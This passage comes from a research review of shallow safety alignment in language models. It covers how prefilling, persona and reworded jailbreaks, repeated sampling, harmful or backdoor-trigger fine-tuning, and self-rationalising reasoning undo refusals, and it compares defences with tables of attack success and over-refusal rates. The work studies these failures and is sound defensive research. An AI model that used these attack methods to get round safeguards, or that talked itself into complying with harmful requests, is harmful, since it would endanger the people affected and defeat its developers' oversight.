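The three types fall in separate regions on a plot of the two signals, and Qwen-2.5-7B shows similar patterns. The model seems to register harm when given a persona but not act on it, while it fails at first to register the harm in a reworded request. Requests disguised as code look almost the same as harmless ones on both signals.

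The results for reworded requests don't fit well with the researchers' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, because these attacks succeeded while that direction was active. A high reading along it is evidently not enough to make the model refuse. This may be because the direction captures only part of what produces refusal, or because the model doesn't decide whether to refuse in a late layer such as layer 27 of 32, where the researchers took their main readings.

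Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks leave the harm signal high, and they used that signal to build a detector. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful prompts that relied on persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety filter from Meta, caught 17.8%. So the information needed to refuse many of these requests was already in Qwen2.

These readings are mostly correlations. A jailbreak prompt differs from a plain request in length, style and format, and any of these could shift the signals without causing the harmful answer. *HARC* also leaves out attacks that use automatically optimised text, on the grounds that Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them, so its account of jailbreaks doesn't cover the attacks that Qi and colleagues thought best fitted the shallow view.

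The harm signal returns during the answer but the model keeps writing, which fits the shallow-alignment view well. Shallow alignment explains why the model doesn't stop, and a weak harm or refusal signal at the end of the prompt helps explain why it started answering.

A harmful answer can also begin after a long refusal, so refusing in the first few words doesn't reliably determine the rest of the answer. Researchers could test how much a jailbreak depends on the opening by taking jailbreak prompts that normally work and starting the model's answer with a refusal. If the model kept refusing, the jailbreak must have worked mainly by changing the first few tokens, but if it soon went back to helping, the prompt must have changed more than that.

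It is even harder to connect jailbreaks to token depth in commercial systems. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, reports that the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models varied more than a hundredfold. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, with no universal jailbreak found for less than an estimated $14,000. But Claude Fable 5 also runs with separate safety classifiers, which may have stopped attacks that would otherwise have worked, so its result doesn't show that the model itself has deeper alignment.

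### How fine-tuning undoes refusal

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a chat model to adapt it to a task. If the training examples are harmful, the model can quickly stop refusing harmful requests. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful questions and answers and tested it after every two gradient steps (updates to the weights).

| Gradient steps | Harmful answers |
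|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

At the start of fine-tuning, the model's loss was much higher on the first few tokens of the harmful answers than on the later ones. Those tokens therefore produced the largest gradients, and after a few steps the model's predictions had changed most at the start of the answer. This would make sense if the aligned model already resembled its base model later in the answer, since it would have little left to learn there.

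*Illusory Safety* (2025), another FAR.AI report, found that fine-tuning could still undo safety training in GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. These were among the latest models customers could fine-tune at the time.

A large change in the opening could still be a side effect of losing safety rather than the cause. To find out, Qi and colleagues kept the harmful data but made it hard for training to change the first five tokens. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token's gradient has the same weight. In their version, the weight at position $t$ is

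$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $r_t$ is how many times more probable the token has become since fine-tuning began. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token becomes more probable, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. They set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token is ten times as probable as before, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 later on. The model can therefore go on learning the body of a harmful answer after it has almost stopped learning the opening.

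They tried this with three harmful datasets and three ordinary ones. Before fine-tuning, both models gave harmful answers less than 2% of the time.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2, ordinary training | Llama-2, opening constrained | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, opening constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
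| Harmful answers tied to a secret trigger (trigger present) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

This is the best evidence that token depth matters for fine-tuning failures, because protecting the opening tokens prevented most of the damage even though the data stayed the same. The constraint reduced performance on the ordinary tasks only slightly, although Llama-2's maths accuracy was 37.4% with it and 41.7% without it.

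The experiment measured whether the models still refused when asked directly, but not whether they had become more capable of continuing a harmful answer, which the weak constraint on later tokens would allow. A model protected in this way could be at least as vulnerable as before to someone who supplies the opening of one. The method also requires a company that controls the training, such as one that sells fine-tuning as a service, because someone with a copy of the weights can leave the constraint out.

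In the table, training on conversation summaries raised Llama-2's rate of harmful answers to 23.4%, while Gemma's stayed at 2.0%. Both models had shallow alignment by Qi and colleagues' measure, so shallowness alone can't explain why ordinary training made only Llama-2 less safe.

### Accounts based on weights and data

Other researchers look for the cause of these failures in the model's weights or in the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) sorts their explanations into two groups. Researchers in the first group study the geometry of gradients. They divide each update into a part that affects safety and a part that doesn't, and attribute the loss of refusals to updates that don't point in a safe direction. Researchers in the second group study distributions of text, and suggest that fine-tuning might pull the model back towards its pretraining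 data, change how often it uses different behaviours, or make it forget some behaviours faster than others.

Huang and colleagues think both groups leave something out. The geometric explanations don't show how a change in the weights alters the model's answers, and the distributional ones describe the result of fine-tuning without explaining how it happens step by step. They try to connect the two with an alignment score $S$, the probability that the model's answer is acceptable. If $a_l$ is the probability of an acceptable answer given the text before position $l$, a small change $\Delta z_l$ in the logits changes the score by approximately

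$$\Delta S \approx \sum_l \mathbb{E}\Big[a_l(1-a_l)\,\big(\tilde\pi_l^{+} - \tilde\pi_l^{-}\big)^{\top} \Delta z_l\Big]$$

Here $\tilde\pi_l^{+}$ is the next-token distribution among answers that turn out acceptable, and $\tilde\pi_l^{-}$ is that distribution among answers that don't. Training changes the score most when it makes tokens that distinguish the two kinds of answer more likely, at a point where the outcome is still uncertain.

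Huang and colleagues connect their result to shallow alignment by arguing that early tokens matter more because short openings are more probable than long ones. That argument is incomplete because there are also many more long openings, and the probabilities of all openings of a given length add up to one. A better reason is that the factor $a_l(1-a_l)$ shrinks on average as the answer goes on, since it is largest when both outcomes are equally likely and zero once the text so far determines the outcome. This is close to Young's argument about harm information, applied to losing alignment instead of gaining it.

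The same factor may help explain the speed of the collapse in Llama-2. The rate of harmful answers rose by 21 percentage points in the first two steps, 54 in the next two and 11 in the last two. A factor that is small when nearly all answers are safe or nearly all are harmful would produce this pattern, but many other learning processes would too.

For fine-tuning by imitation, Huang and colleagues divide the change into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current habits. In a simplified case where training on one piece of text doesn't spill over to others, the rebound force at one position is

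$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -a \sum_i (\tilde\pi_i^{+})^2 + (1-a) \sum_j (\tilde\pi_j^{-})^2$$

The sums of squares measure how narrow each distribution is. Suppose a model gives an acceptable answer 99% of the time, and its harmful answers are spread evenly over five possible first tokens. If all its refusals start with the same token, the rebound force is about −0.99. If its refusals are spread evenly over ten first tokens, the force is only about −0.10. A negative force pushes the model away from alignment, so refusals that start the same way should be easier to undo.

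This would make the stock phrases of chat models a weakness in themselves. Huang and colleagues report that less varied safety training led to a stronger rebound, which fits the prediction. But repetitive openings don't explain the puzzle about Gemma, because it began 96.7% of its refusals with "I am unable", making them about as repetitive as Llama-2's. The difference may come from how strongly the summaries affected the weights each model uses for refusal, as the geometric explanations would suggest, but someone would need to measure this in both models.

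The theory also predicts that alignment leaves a trace after fine-tuning has undone it. Huang and colleagues found that models relearned safe behaviour faster than they had first learned it, and saw the same effect with emergent misalignment and with positive or negative sentiment. Zhao and colleagues found that a model's harm signal largely survived malicious fine-tuning even though its refusals didn't. Both findings suggest that a model can lose its refusals while keeping much of what they depended on. This could easily go undetected in a comparison of output probabilities along the answer.

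Huang and colleagues' equations hold for small updates and assume that the way training on one text affects another stays roughly stable. Short fine-tuning runs on base models support this assumption, but it may not hold for longer training. The theory does not conflict with the constraint experiment. Protecting the first five tokens limits the updates where the outcome is most uncertain, so it should help under both accounts.

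### Which failures greater depth would prevent

A useful test of whether shallow training explains a failure is whether the failure would disappear if the model could return to a refusal at any point in its answer. Prefilling would stop working almost by definition. Repeated sampling would also stop working, because an unlucky opening would no longer lead to a complete harmful answer. Jailbreaks that use a persona or reword the request would probably become less effective, because the harm signal is strong by the time the model is writing.

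It is less clear that training a model to stop partway through an answer would work against requests disguised as code, because the harm signal stays weaker even during the answer and the model may not detect the harm. Developers may have to improve the model's judgment of harm too. The benefit against optimised prompts is also uncertain, because an attacker could search for text that keeps the model from stopping later.

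Shallow alignment can explain how harmful fine-tuning removes refusals so quickly, but deeper alignment wouldn't prevent it. Protecting the opening tokens of a response prevented most of the damage in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but someone who can train a model to stop refusing at the first token can also train it to stop refusing at the hundredth. Greater token depth might only make this slower or require more data.

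## Where the decision forms in reasoning models and diffusion models

Most of the evidence for shallow alignment comes from models that answer immediately, so their first word already begins a refusal or a harmful answer. Many newer models first write a chain of thought, which can be very long. Their first token begins the reasoning, and a token such as "Okay" can lead to either a refusal or instructions for a crime. The outcome could therefore depend on any point from the start of the reasoning to the start of the answer.

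### How much depends on the reasoning

In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave four open models 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and some borderline. They sampled five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers for each chain. In all four models, the answers varied less within one chain than between chains. The variation would be about equal if the outcome were determined before the reasoning began, so the reasoning affects whether a model refuses.

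To find where in the chain this happens, they picked prompts for which the reasoning made the most difference, cut each chain after every sentence, and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (R1-Llama), a Llama model trained to imitate the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, the outcome often depended on the first sentence alone. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome settled more gradually.

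Small differences in how the reasoning began could decide whether a model complied. For one harmful request, R1-Llama's average compliance score was 0.98 out of 1 when its reasoning began by treating the request as a problem to work out, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking. R1-Qwen, a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher, scored 1.00 and 0.13 with the same two openings. This looks a lot like shallow alignment, except that the outcome depends on the first sentence rather than the first few words.

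Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation may be the cause, because a model trained to copy finished reasoning could learn to imitate it without learning to use it. But R1-Llama is also smaller than GPT-OSS-20B and has no documented safety training of its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation.

### The loss of the refusal signal at the first token

In September 2026, Yang, Yu and colleagues reported in *First Token Matters* a problem that occurs even earlier, at the first token of the reasoning. They compared R1-Llama and two sizes of R1-Qwen with ordinary chat models from the same families. In each chat model, they found the attention heads that mattered most for refusal, switched them off, and used the change in activations to compute a refusal vector for each layer. They then scored each token in both the chat model and its reasoning counterpart. The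 score is the dot product of the residual stream and the refusal vector, averaged across layers, so a higher score means a stronger signal for refusal.

While the models read a harmful request, the reasoning model's score stayed fairly close to the chat model's. At the first token each model wrote, the chat model's score stayed high but the reasoning model's dropped sharply. Yang and colleagues call this drop Onset Refusal Collapse. Relative to the average size of the scores, the gap between the two models widened by 189% for R1-Llama, 100% for the 14-billion-parameter R1-Qwen and 20% for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Qwen.

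They used the logit lens to look for the cause, and sorted the responses to harmful requests by whether the model eventually refused. In both groups, "Okay" and "Alright" rose towards the top of the predictions in the deep layers, while "I" and "Sorry" fell. By the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 55% and "Alright" 45%, which left almost no probability for the words that usually start a refusal.

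The model opens affirmatively whether or not it goes on to refuse, so the opening alone can't explain the harmful answers. R1-Llama's score also dropped on harmless prompts. The measure may be partly responsible, because Yang and colleagues chose the attention heads by how much they favoured "I" over "Sure" as the next token. The score could reflect how likely a model is to begin with "I", which a reasoning model is unlikely to do. R1-Qwen, a smaller model, had a much smaller collapse than R1-Llama but gave more harmful answers.

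Changing the start of the reasoning gives better evidence that it matters. The table shows the share of harmful answers on the prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark:

| Change at the start of the reasoning | R1-Llama, 8B | R1-Qwen, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 49.2% |
| The word "Safety" supplied | 4.5% | 20.1% |
| An eight-token reminder about safety supplied | 10.5% | 24.6% |
| Refusal vectors added at the first token | 7.4% | 15.0% |
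| SafeToken | 2.2% | 4.8% |

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy called SafeToken. They add an artificial token after the request and train only its embedding (the vector that represents the token) on 1,000 examples. In R1-Llama, this means adjusting 4,096 numbers. A token trained for the beginning of the prompt instead gave no protection.

With the remedy, R1-Llama refused 11.6% of harmless prompts, up from 5.2%, and the smaller R1-Qwen refused 37.2%, up from 13.2%. Both models still gave harmful answers to about a quarter of the jailbreak prompts in WildJailbreak, down from about half. Yang and colleagues suspect that many jailbreaks stop the model from recognising the harm, which a token placed after the request can't fix.

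These results show that the start of the reasoning is a good place to intervene, but not that the collapse of the refusal signal causes the harmful answers. The word "Safety" also gives the model a subject to think about, so it would probably help even if the signal had never dropped.

### Whether later reasoning changes the outcome

Two reasoning chains that both begin with "Okay" can already differ inside the model in ways that predict whether it will refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained probes on the last layer's activations at the first reasoning token of four open models. The probes predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only that first token did little or no better than guessing.

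They also found that after the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Between 15% and 34% of chains switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the answer. Switches that did have an effect usually moved the answer in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation seems to occur, but rarely.

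The probe result is limited evidence for an early decision. If a model always refuses requests about one subject and always answers requests about another, a probe can predict the outcome well just by recognising the subject. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by studying requests that the same model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Together, the two studies suggest that the outcome is nearly fixed for most requests, and that the early reasoning often settles the rest.

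An earlier paper, *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025), also used a probe to follow refusal through the reasoning, but found the critical point at the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, including R1-Llama and R1-Qwen, the probe's score rose, levelled off, and then fell abruptly at the fixed tokens that close the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no fall. Yin and colleagues traced the fall to a small set of attention heads, and switching some of them off reduced harmful answers to below 10%.

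These findings seem to conflict, because one has the refusal signal collapsing at the first token and the other has it lasting until the end of the reasoning in the same models. The most likely explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Yin and colleagues trained their probe on refusals of harmful requests and ordinary answers to harmless ones, so it may detect a harmful subject, which the model keeps discussing throughout its reasoning. The score used by Yang and colleagues is closer to a measure of readiness to start refusing. If this is right, these models keep detecting harm but fail to turn that into a refusal, which would fit the view that detecting harm and refusing are separate processes.

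### Models that talk themselves into complying

This failure is sometimes visible in the text. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) studied chat models before and after other developers trained them to reason about mathematics, code or science. The models gave harmful answers to less than 5% of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts before this training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. The increase appeared in models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and with several training methods.

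In many of these cases, the model's reasoning supplied an innocent explanation that wasn't in the prompt, such as that the user was a security professional or that the question was hypothetical. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly stated that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the prompts as unsafe, so they could still recognize harmful requests. The common excuses didn't appear in the 1,000 reasoning examples used to train the s1.1 family of models, so those models had not copied them from there.

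Excuses of this kind accompanied only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so something else must explain the rest. To measure what an excuse does, Yong and Bach took 102 cases from s1.1-7B and had the model rewrite each excuse until it no longer justified complying. The original excuses strengthened a signal for compliance in the activations and weakened a signal for perceived harm, while the rewritten sentences barely changed either. Adding the harm signal back right after an excuse often made the model refuse, so the decision was not yet final at that point.

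But the compliance signal was already strong at the last token of the request, before s1.1-7B had written anything. In the original chat model, it was strongly negative. Reasoning training seems to have made the model more willing to help with anything, and that willingness may partly explain the excuses.

An experiment by Yong and Bach supports this reading. They retrained s1.1-7B after adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety to its 1,000 ordinary training examples. The model then refused more than 95% of harmful requests without getting worse at reasoning. But the new data didn't stop it from rationalising, since about 37% of its safe answers still followed reasoning that contained an excuse.

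### Deliberative alignment

Reasoning might instead make safety deeper, because it gives a model many chances to notice that a request is harmful. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, a method based on this idea. As Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant safety policy, and writes its reasoning and an answer. The developers remove the policy from the text, discard poor examples, and train a model on what remains, so that it learns to recall the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning often follows.

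GPT-OSS-20B was trained with deliberative alignment, and its gradual route to refusal is what we would expect if deliberation mattered. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that ablating a refusal direction removed refusal less reliably from reasoning models than from ordinary chat models, and typically lowered the reasoning models' scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5% to 30%. The same was true of the distilled models, though, so deliberative alignment can't be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS-20B was still vulnerable to the combined jailbreaks that Shida and colleagues tried.

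Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method on six small chat models, which learned from the reasoning of seven larger or more capable ones. The trained models still gave harmful answers to some requests, but for many of those requests, more than half of eight sampled answers were safe. The harmful answers were closer than the safe ones to what the model would have written before training, as measured by KL divergence and activation similarity.

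Based on this finding, the researchers sampled eight answers and kept the one whose activations least resembled the original model's. This reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and still helped after reinforcement learning. They describe the loss of general ability as minimal, but scores fell by 7.6% in maths and 11.4% on a test of general knowledge. The models apparently follow their new habit of reasoning about safety on some runs but not others. They learned this reasoning from other models, whereas in OpenAI's version a model can learn from its own reasoning, so the results may not apply to that version.

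Other tests of safety reasoning are less encouraging. Ri and colleagues tried six training methods on four models, and most reduced one kind of error but increased another. With one method, Qwen3-8B's harmful answers fell from 86.9% to 30.9% on a deliberately hard set of prompts, but its refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.0% to 44.6%. Turning reasoning on didn't make any of the four models better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

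*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered a harmful goal in fragments through a long text, so that the harm wasn't obvious and reasoning should help most. Two safety-trained versions of R1-Qwen refused every time when the goal was stated outright, but less reliably when they had to piece it together. They also refused 36% and 41% of harmless requests, up from 1.6%.

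Longer reasoning may also bring risks. In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026), the damage from one kind of disturbance to the model grew from 6.67 percentage points without reasoning to 12.51 at the greatest reasoning depth. The evidence so far, mostly from small open models, supports training on safety reasoning to increase refusals, but gives much less support to the idea that these models refuse because they have reasoned through the request.

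### Committing to a decision before the reply

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) bases its defense on shallowness. If a short stretch of text largely determines the rest, developers can put an explicit safety decision there. The model writes a brief assessment of what the user really wants, then a line stating whether it will comply or refuse, and then the reply. The method is for conversations in which an attacker spreads a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages.

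The explicit decision makes training simple. The researchers know in advance whether each training conversation is harmful, so a rule can reward the model when its written decision is right and a reply follows, without another model judging the reply. This reward raised the average rate of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. But on one test of over-refusal, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 30.0% to 54.4% in the Llama model and from 15.6% to 56.8% in the Qwen model.

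The divergence between the trained and untrained models spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, but these terms refer only to the positions where the trained model would usually write them. The researchers measured the divergence along an ordinary reply by the original model, which contains neither an assessment nor a decision, so the result is less informative than it sounds.

Overwriting the decision is a much better test. Forcing the word for refusal into the decision line made even an untrained model that had only the instructions reply safely every time. Forcing the opposite decision made the untrained models much less safe. The trained models stayed far safer than the untrained ones, and one version of Llama was almost as safe as when its decision was left alone. So the decision affects the reply, but training also changed how the models reply after the decision.

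The paper argues that the method removes the single point of attack that shallow alignment creates. Its own results suggest that the method mostly moves this point to the decision line, because the protection depends heavily on that one short line. When the researchers trained a model without it, safety fell on every benchmark, and the model was less safe than the original against attacks written by people. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety much less.

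The researchers also forced a refusal decision and then supplied the first words of a harmful reply. In the untrained models, a handful of tokens undid most of the protection. The trained Llama lost its protection gradually, so it had gained some depth, but the trained Qwen3 did only slightly better than its untrained version. An attacker who can write into the model's output can therefore still insert text just after the decision. Attacking is harder for someone who can only send messages, since the trained models almost never switched to complying with direct harmful requests when the sampling settings changed.

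### Refusal without a first token

All these models write their text from first word to last, so it is hard to tell whether the first words matter because they are written first or because they appear first in the text. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two, because they can fill in a word in the middle of the answer before the first word. They start with a row of blanks, predict a token for every blank at once, and fill in, or commit, only some of them. They then predict the remaining blanks again, given the committed tokens, and repeat this over many steps.

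Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Before the first step, they placed a short phrase agreeing to help at different points in a 128-token answer, and left the model to fill in the rest. The phrase always came first in time, and only its position changed. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

| Position of the phrase | LLaDA | Dream |
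|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% |
| An eighth of the way through | 71.9% | 31.6% |
| A quarter | 51.1% | 20.5% |
| Halfway | 38.3% | 5.1% |
| Three-quarters | 29.7% | 5.1% |

In LLaDA, an early commitment had a large effect even near the end of the answer, so timing matters in addition to position. In Dream, early commitments had little effect from the middle of the answer onward. Wang and colleagues conclude that early commitments matter regardless of position, which fits LLaDA much better than Dream. Position clearly still matters in both models, even though neither has to write from left to right.

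They also tested timing by committing a single refusal word at different steps. Committing it in the first few steps made the base models safer, but doing so after about the eighth step had little effect. However, they committed the word only if it was already the model's top prediction somewhere in the answer. If that happened less often at later steps, part of the drop in effect would be due to fewer interventions.

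Harmful answers usually contained the beginnings of a refusal. Wang and colleagues checked whether a word associated with refusal was ever the top prediction at any of the first 16 positions, and whether the model went on to commit one:

| Type of answer | Refusal word predicted | Refusal word committed | Average steps the signal lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, unsafe | 98.0% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98.0% | 21.3 |
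| Dream, unsafe | 96.0% | 2.0% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

The 98% figure is based on a lenient test, which counts a refusal word even if it appears at only one position for one step. The list of refusal words for Dream also includes "information" and "really", which can easily appear in a helpful answer. The duration of the signal is more informative. In unsafe answers, the signal faded before the model committed to it, and other words replaced it.

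Wang and colleagues therefore changed the decoding so that the model commits a refusal word early if the refusal signal stays strong for three steps in a row and exceeds the compliance signal. On HarmBench requests combined with a jailbreak designed for diffusion models, this reduced harmful answers from 26.5% to 12.75% in Dream and from 40.5% to 34.0% in LLaDA, with almost no loss in maths performance. LLaDA's refusal signals were apparently often too weak or too brief to trigger the rule.

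## Whether safety can be trained deeper, and what that gains

Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no practice at recovering once it has started a harmful answer. Some researchers try to provide it by changing the training examples. Others check for harm while the model writes, retrain the activations that represent harm and refusal, or rewrite the refusals the model learns from. Methods that train or check for recovery make prefilling attacks much less successful in small open models. Results against other attacks are less consistent, and the best tend to come from tests that closely resemble the training.

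### Practice at returning to refusal

Qi and colleagues made 256 training examples, each with a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the model trained on the request followed directly by the refusal. Otherwise, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer came between the request and the refusal, with $k$ drawn at random from 1 to 100. In those cases the text switches abruptly to a refusal, often in mid-sentence, which rarely happens in ordinary training data.

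To preserve the model's other behaviour, they added harmless instructions $x'$ with the answers $y'$ that the model already gave to them. The full training loss is

$$0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The first term counts only the refusal's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful opening. Qi and colleagues gave this extra training to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of aligning a base model from scratch, because the chat model's original training pipeline isn't public.

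| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text in the prompt, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text in the prompt, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

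The sampling attack succeeded less often after the training, which is good evidence for the shallow view because the training examples had nothing to do with sampling. Attacks using optimised text still worked nearly one time in five, perhaps because the text stays in the prompt throughout the answer.

The training reduced the model's ability only slightly. Its score on AlpacaEval, which rates the quality of its answers, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and programming changed by at most 1.3 points. Fine-tuning on harmless data damaged its safety slightly less than before, but fine-tuning on harmful data still removed it.

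All the prefilled openings in this test were shorter than the longest ones in training. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested much longer openings on a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received recovery training. After a harmful opening of 500 tokens, this model refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time on four benchmarks, while the model without recovery training refused at most 1.3% of the time. If the training used openings of up to 100 tokens, as in the original recipe, the model learned to recover from openings much longer than its training examples, though much less reliably than from shorter ones.

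The same tests showed two serious weaknesses in recovery training. It gave Gemma no protection against one automated prompt-rewriting attack, which succeeded 92% of the time before the training and 94% after. Its effect was also easy to undo. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless data, the refusal rate with 100 harmful tokens supplied fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues got a more encouraging result for harmless fine-tuning, but they used a different model. Fine-tuning may also wear away the ability to recover before it affects the first refusal.

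### Training on more of the answer

Bach and colleagues see shallow alignment as unfinished learning, and they call their remedy targeted completion. At each position in a harmful answer, they find the 100 tokens that the base model favours most strongly over the aligned model. They add a penalty for the size of these tokens' logits $z_v$, and train the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the effect of alignment:

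$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{completion}} = \lambda \sum_{v \in M} z_v^2, \qquad z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\, z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\, z_{\text{base}}$$

Here $M$ is the set of 100 tokens. If the aligned model gives "Sorry" a logit of 5 and the base model gives it 1, the teacher gives it 5.8. The penalty is an odd choice because it pulls logits towards zero instead of lowering them, so it would raise a negative logit and could make that token more likely. The exaggerated teacher is easier to justify.

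They trained on the 330 HEx-PHI requests with harmful answers, and used school maths problems to preserve other abilities.

| Model | Prefilling success before | Prefilling success after | Harmful answers after ordinary fine-tuning, original model | The same, with targeted completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
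| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

Scores on a broad knowledge test changed by less than one point in every model. The benefit varied a lot between models, and prefilling still worked on the Qwen-2.5 model nearly half the time. Bach and colleagues compared their method, targeted completion, with recovery training only on Llama-2, where the two performed almost equally. Prefilling succeeded 0.5% of the time with targeted completion and 0.8% with recovery training. After ordinary fine-tuning, 4.4% of answers were harmful with either method.

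They also suggest that the training made Qwen-3 deliberate more. Under prefilling, the share of its answers that explicitly discussed safety rose from 37.8% to 60.2%. But deliberation probably explains little of the improvement, because 85% of the answers that discussed safety were safe, compared with 82% of those that didn't.

Lyu and colleagues think recovery training is too narrow because it only teaches a model to recover from harmful text at the start of an answer. They tested answers that begin as refusals and turn harmful partway through. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued the harmful text more than 75% of the time.

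Their remedy borrows from adversarial training, in which a model practises on the hardest cases that a search can find. For each refusal in the training data, they consider 32 places where harm could appear, and give the text $\tau$ up to each place a score:

$$\Phi(\tau) = \overline{\log p}(\text{harmful continuation} \mid \tau) - \max_j\, \overline{\log p}(\text{refusal}_j \mid \tau)$$

The bars denote an average over tokens, and $j$ runs over four short refusals. A high score means the model is much more inclined to continue the harmful response than to refuse. The method picks the place with the highest score and trains the model to return to the refusal from there. This choice depends on the current model, so the training examples change as the model improves.

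The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat after three kinds of extra training:

| Extra training | Harm at the start, 25 tokens | Harm at the start, 100 tokens | Harm partway through, 25 tokens | Harm partway through, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery training | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial training | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

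Lyu and colleagues say recovery training transfers poorly to harm that arises later. This seems too harsh, since the training prevented well over half of these failures. Their version may also have been weaker than the original by Qi and colleagues, because every harmful passage in its training was 50 tokens long, while the original varied the length up to 100 tokens.

Adversarial training worked best against the kind of harm used in its training. It had no advantage at the start of the answer, and in Gemma-2-9B it did worse there than recovery training: attacks with 25-token openings succeeded 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.1% after recovery training. Adversarial training also reduced the success rate of optimised prompts against Llama-2 from 34.5% to 2.5%. That comparison is with the original model, so it doesn't show whether searching for the hardest place helped or whether any recovery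 training would have worked as well.

### Why the starting figures differ

Before any remedy, prefilling succeeds against Llama-2-7B-Chat 57.0% of the time in Qi and colleagues' tests with 40 tokens, 23.0% in Bach and colleagues' tests, and 80.4% in Lyu and colleagues' tests with 50 tokens, so the three tests can't all be measuring the same thing.

One reason is that the openings differ in length and content. Bach and colleagues report a success rate against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct of 47.5% when four tokens are supplied and 90.1% when a complete target sentence is supplied. The test requests also differ. Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues used HEx-PHI, while Bach and colleagues mostly used AdvBench.

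Lyu and colleagues also started from a different model, which they had already fine-tuned on ordinary refusals and harmless instructions so that all three methods would get similar amounts of training. This is a sensible control, but training on the harmless instructions may have weakened the model's safety.

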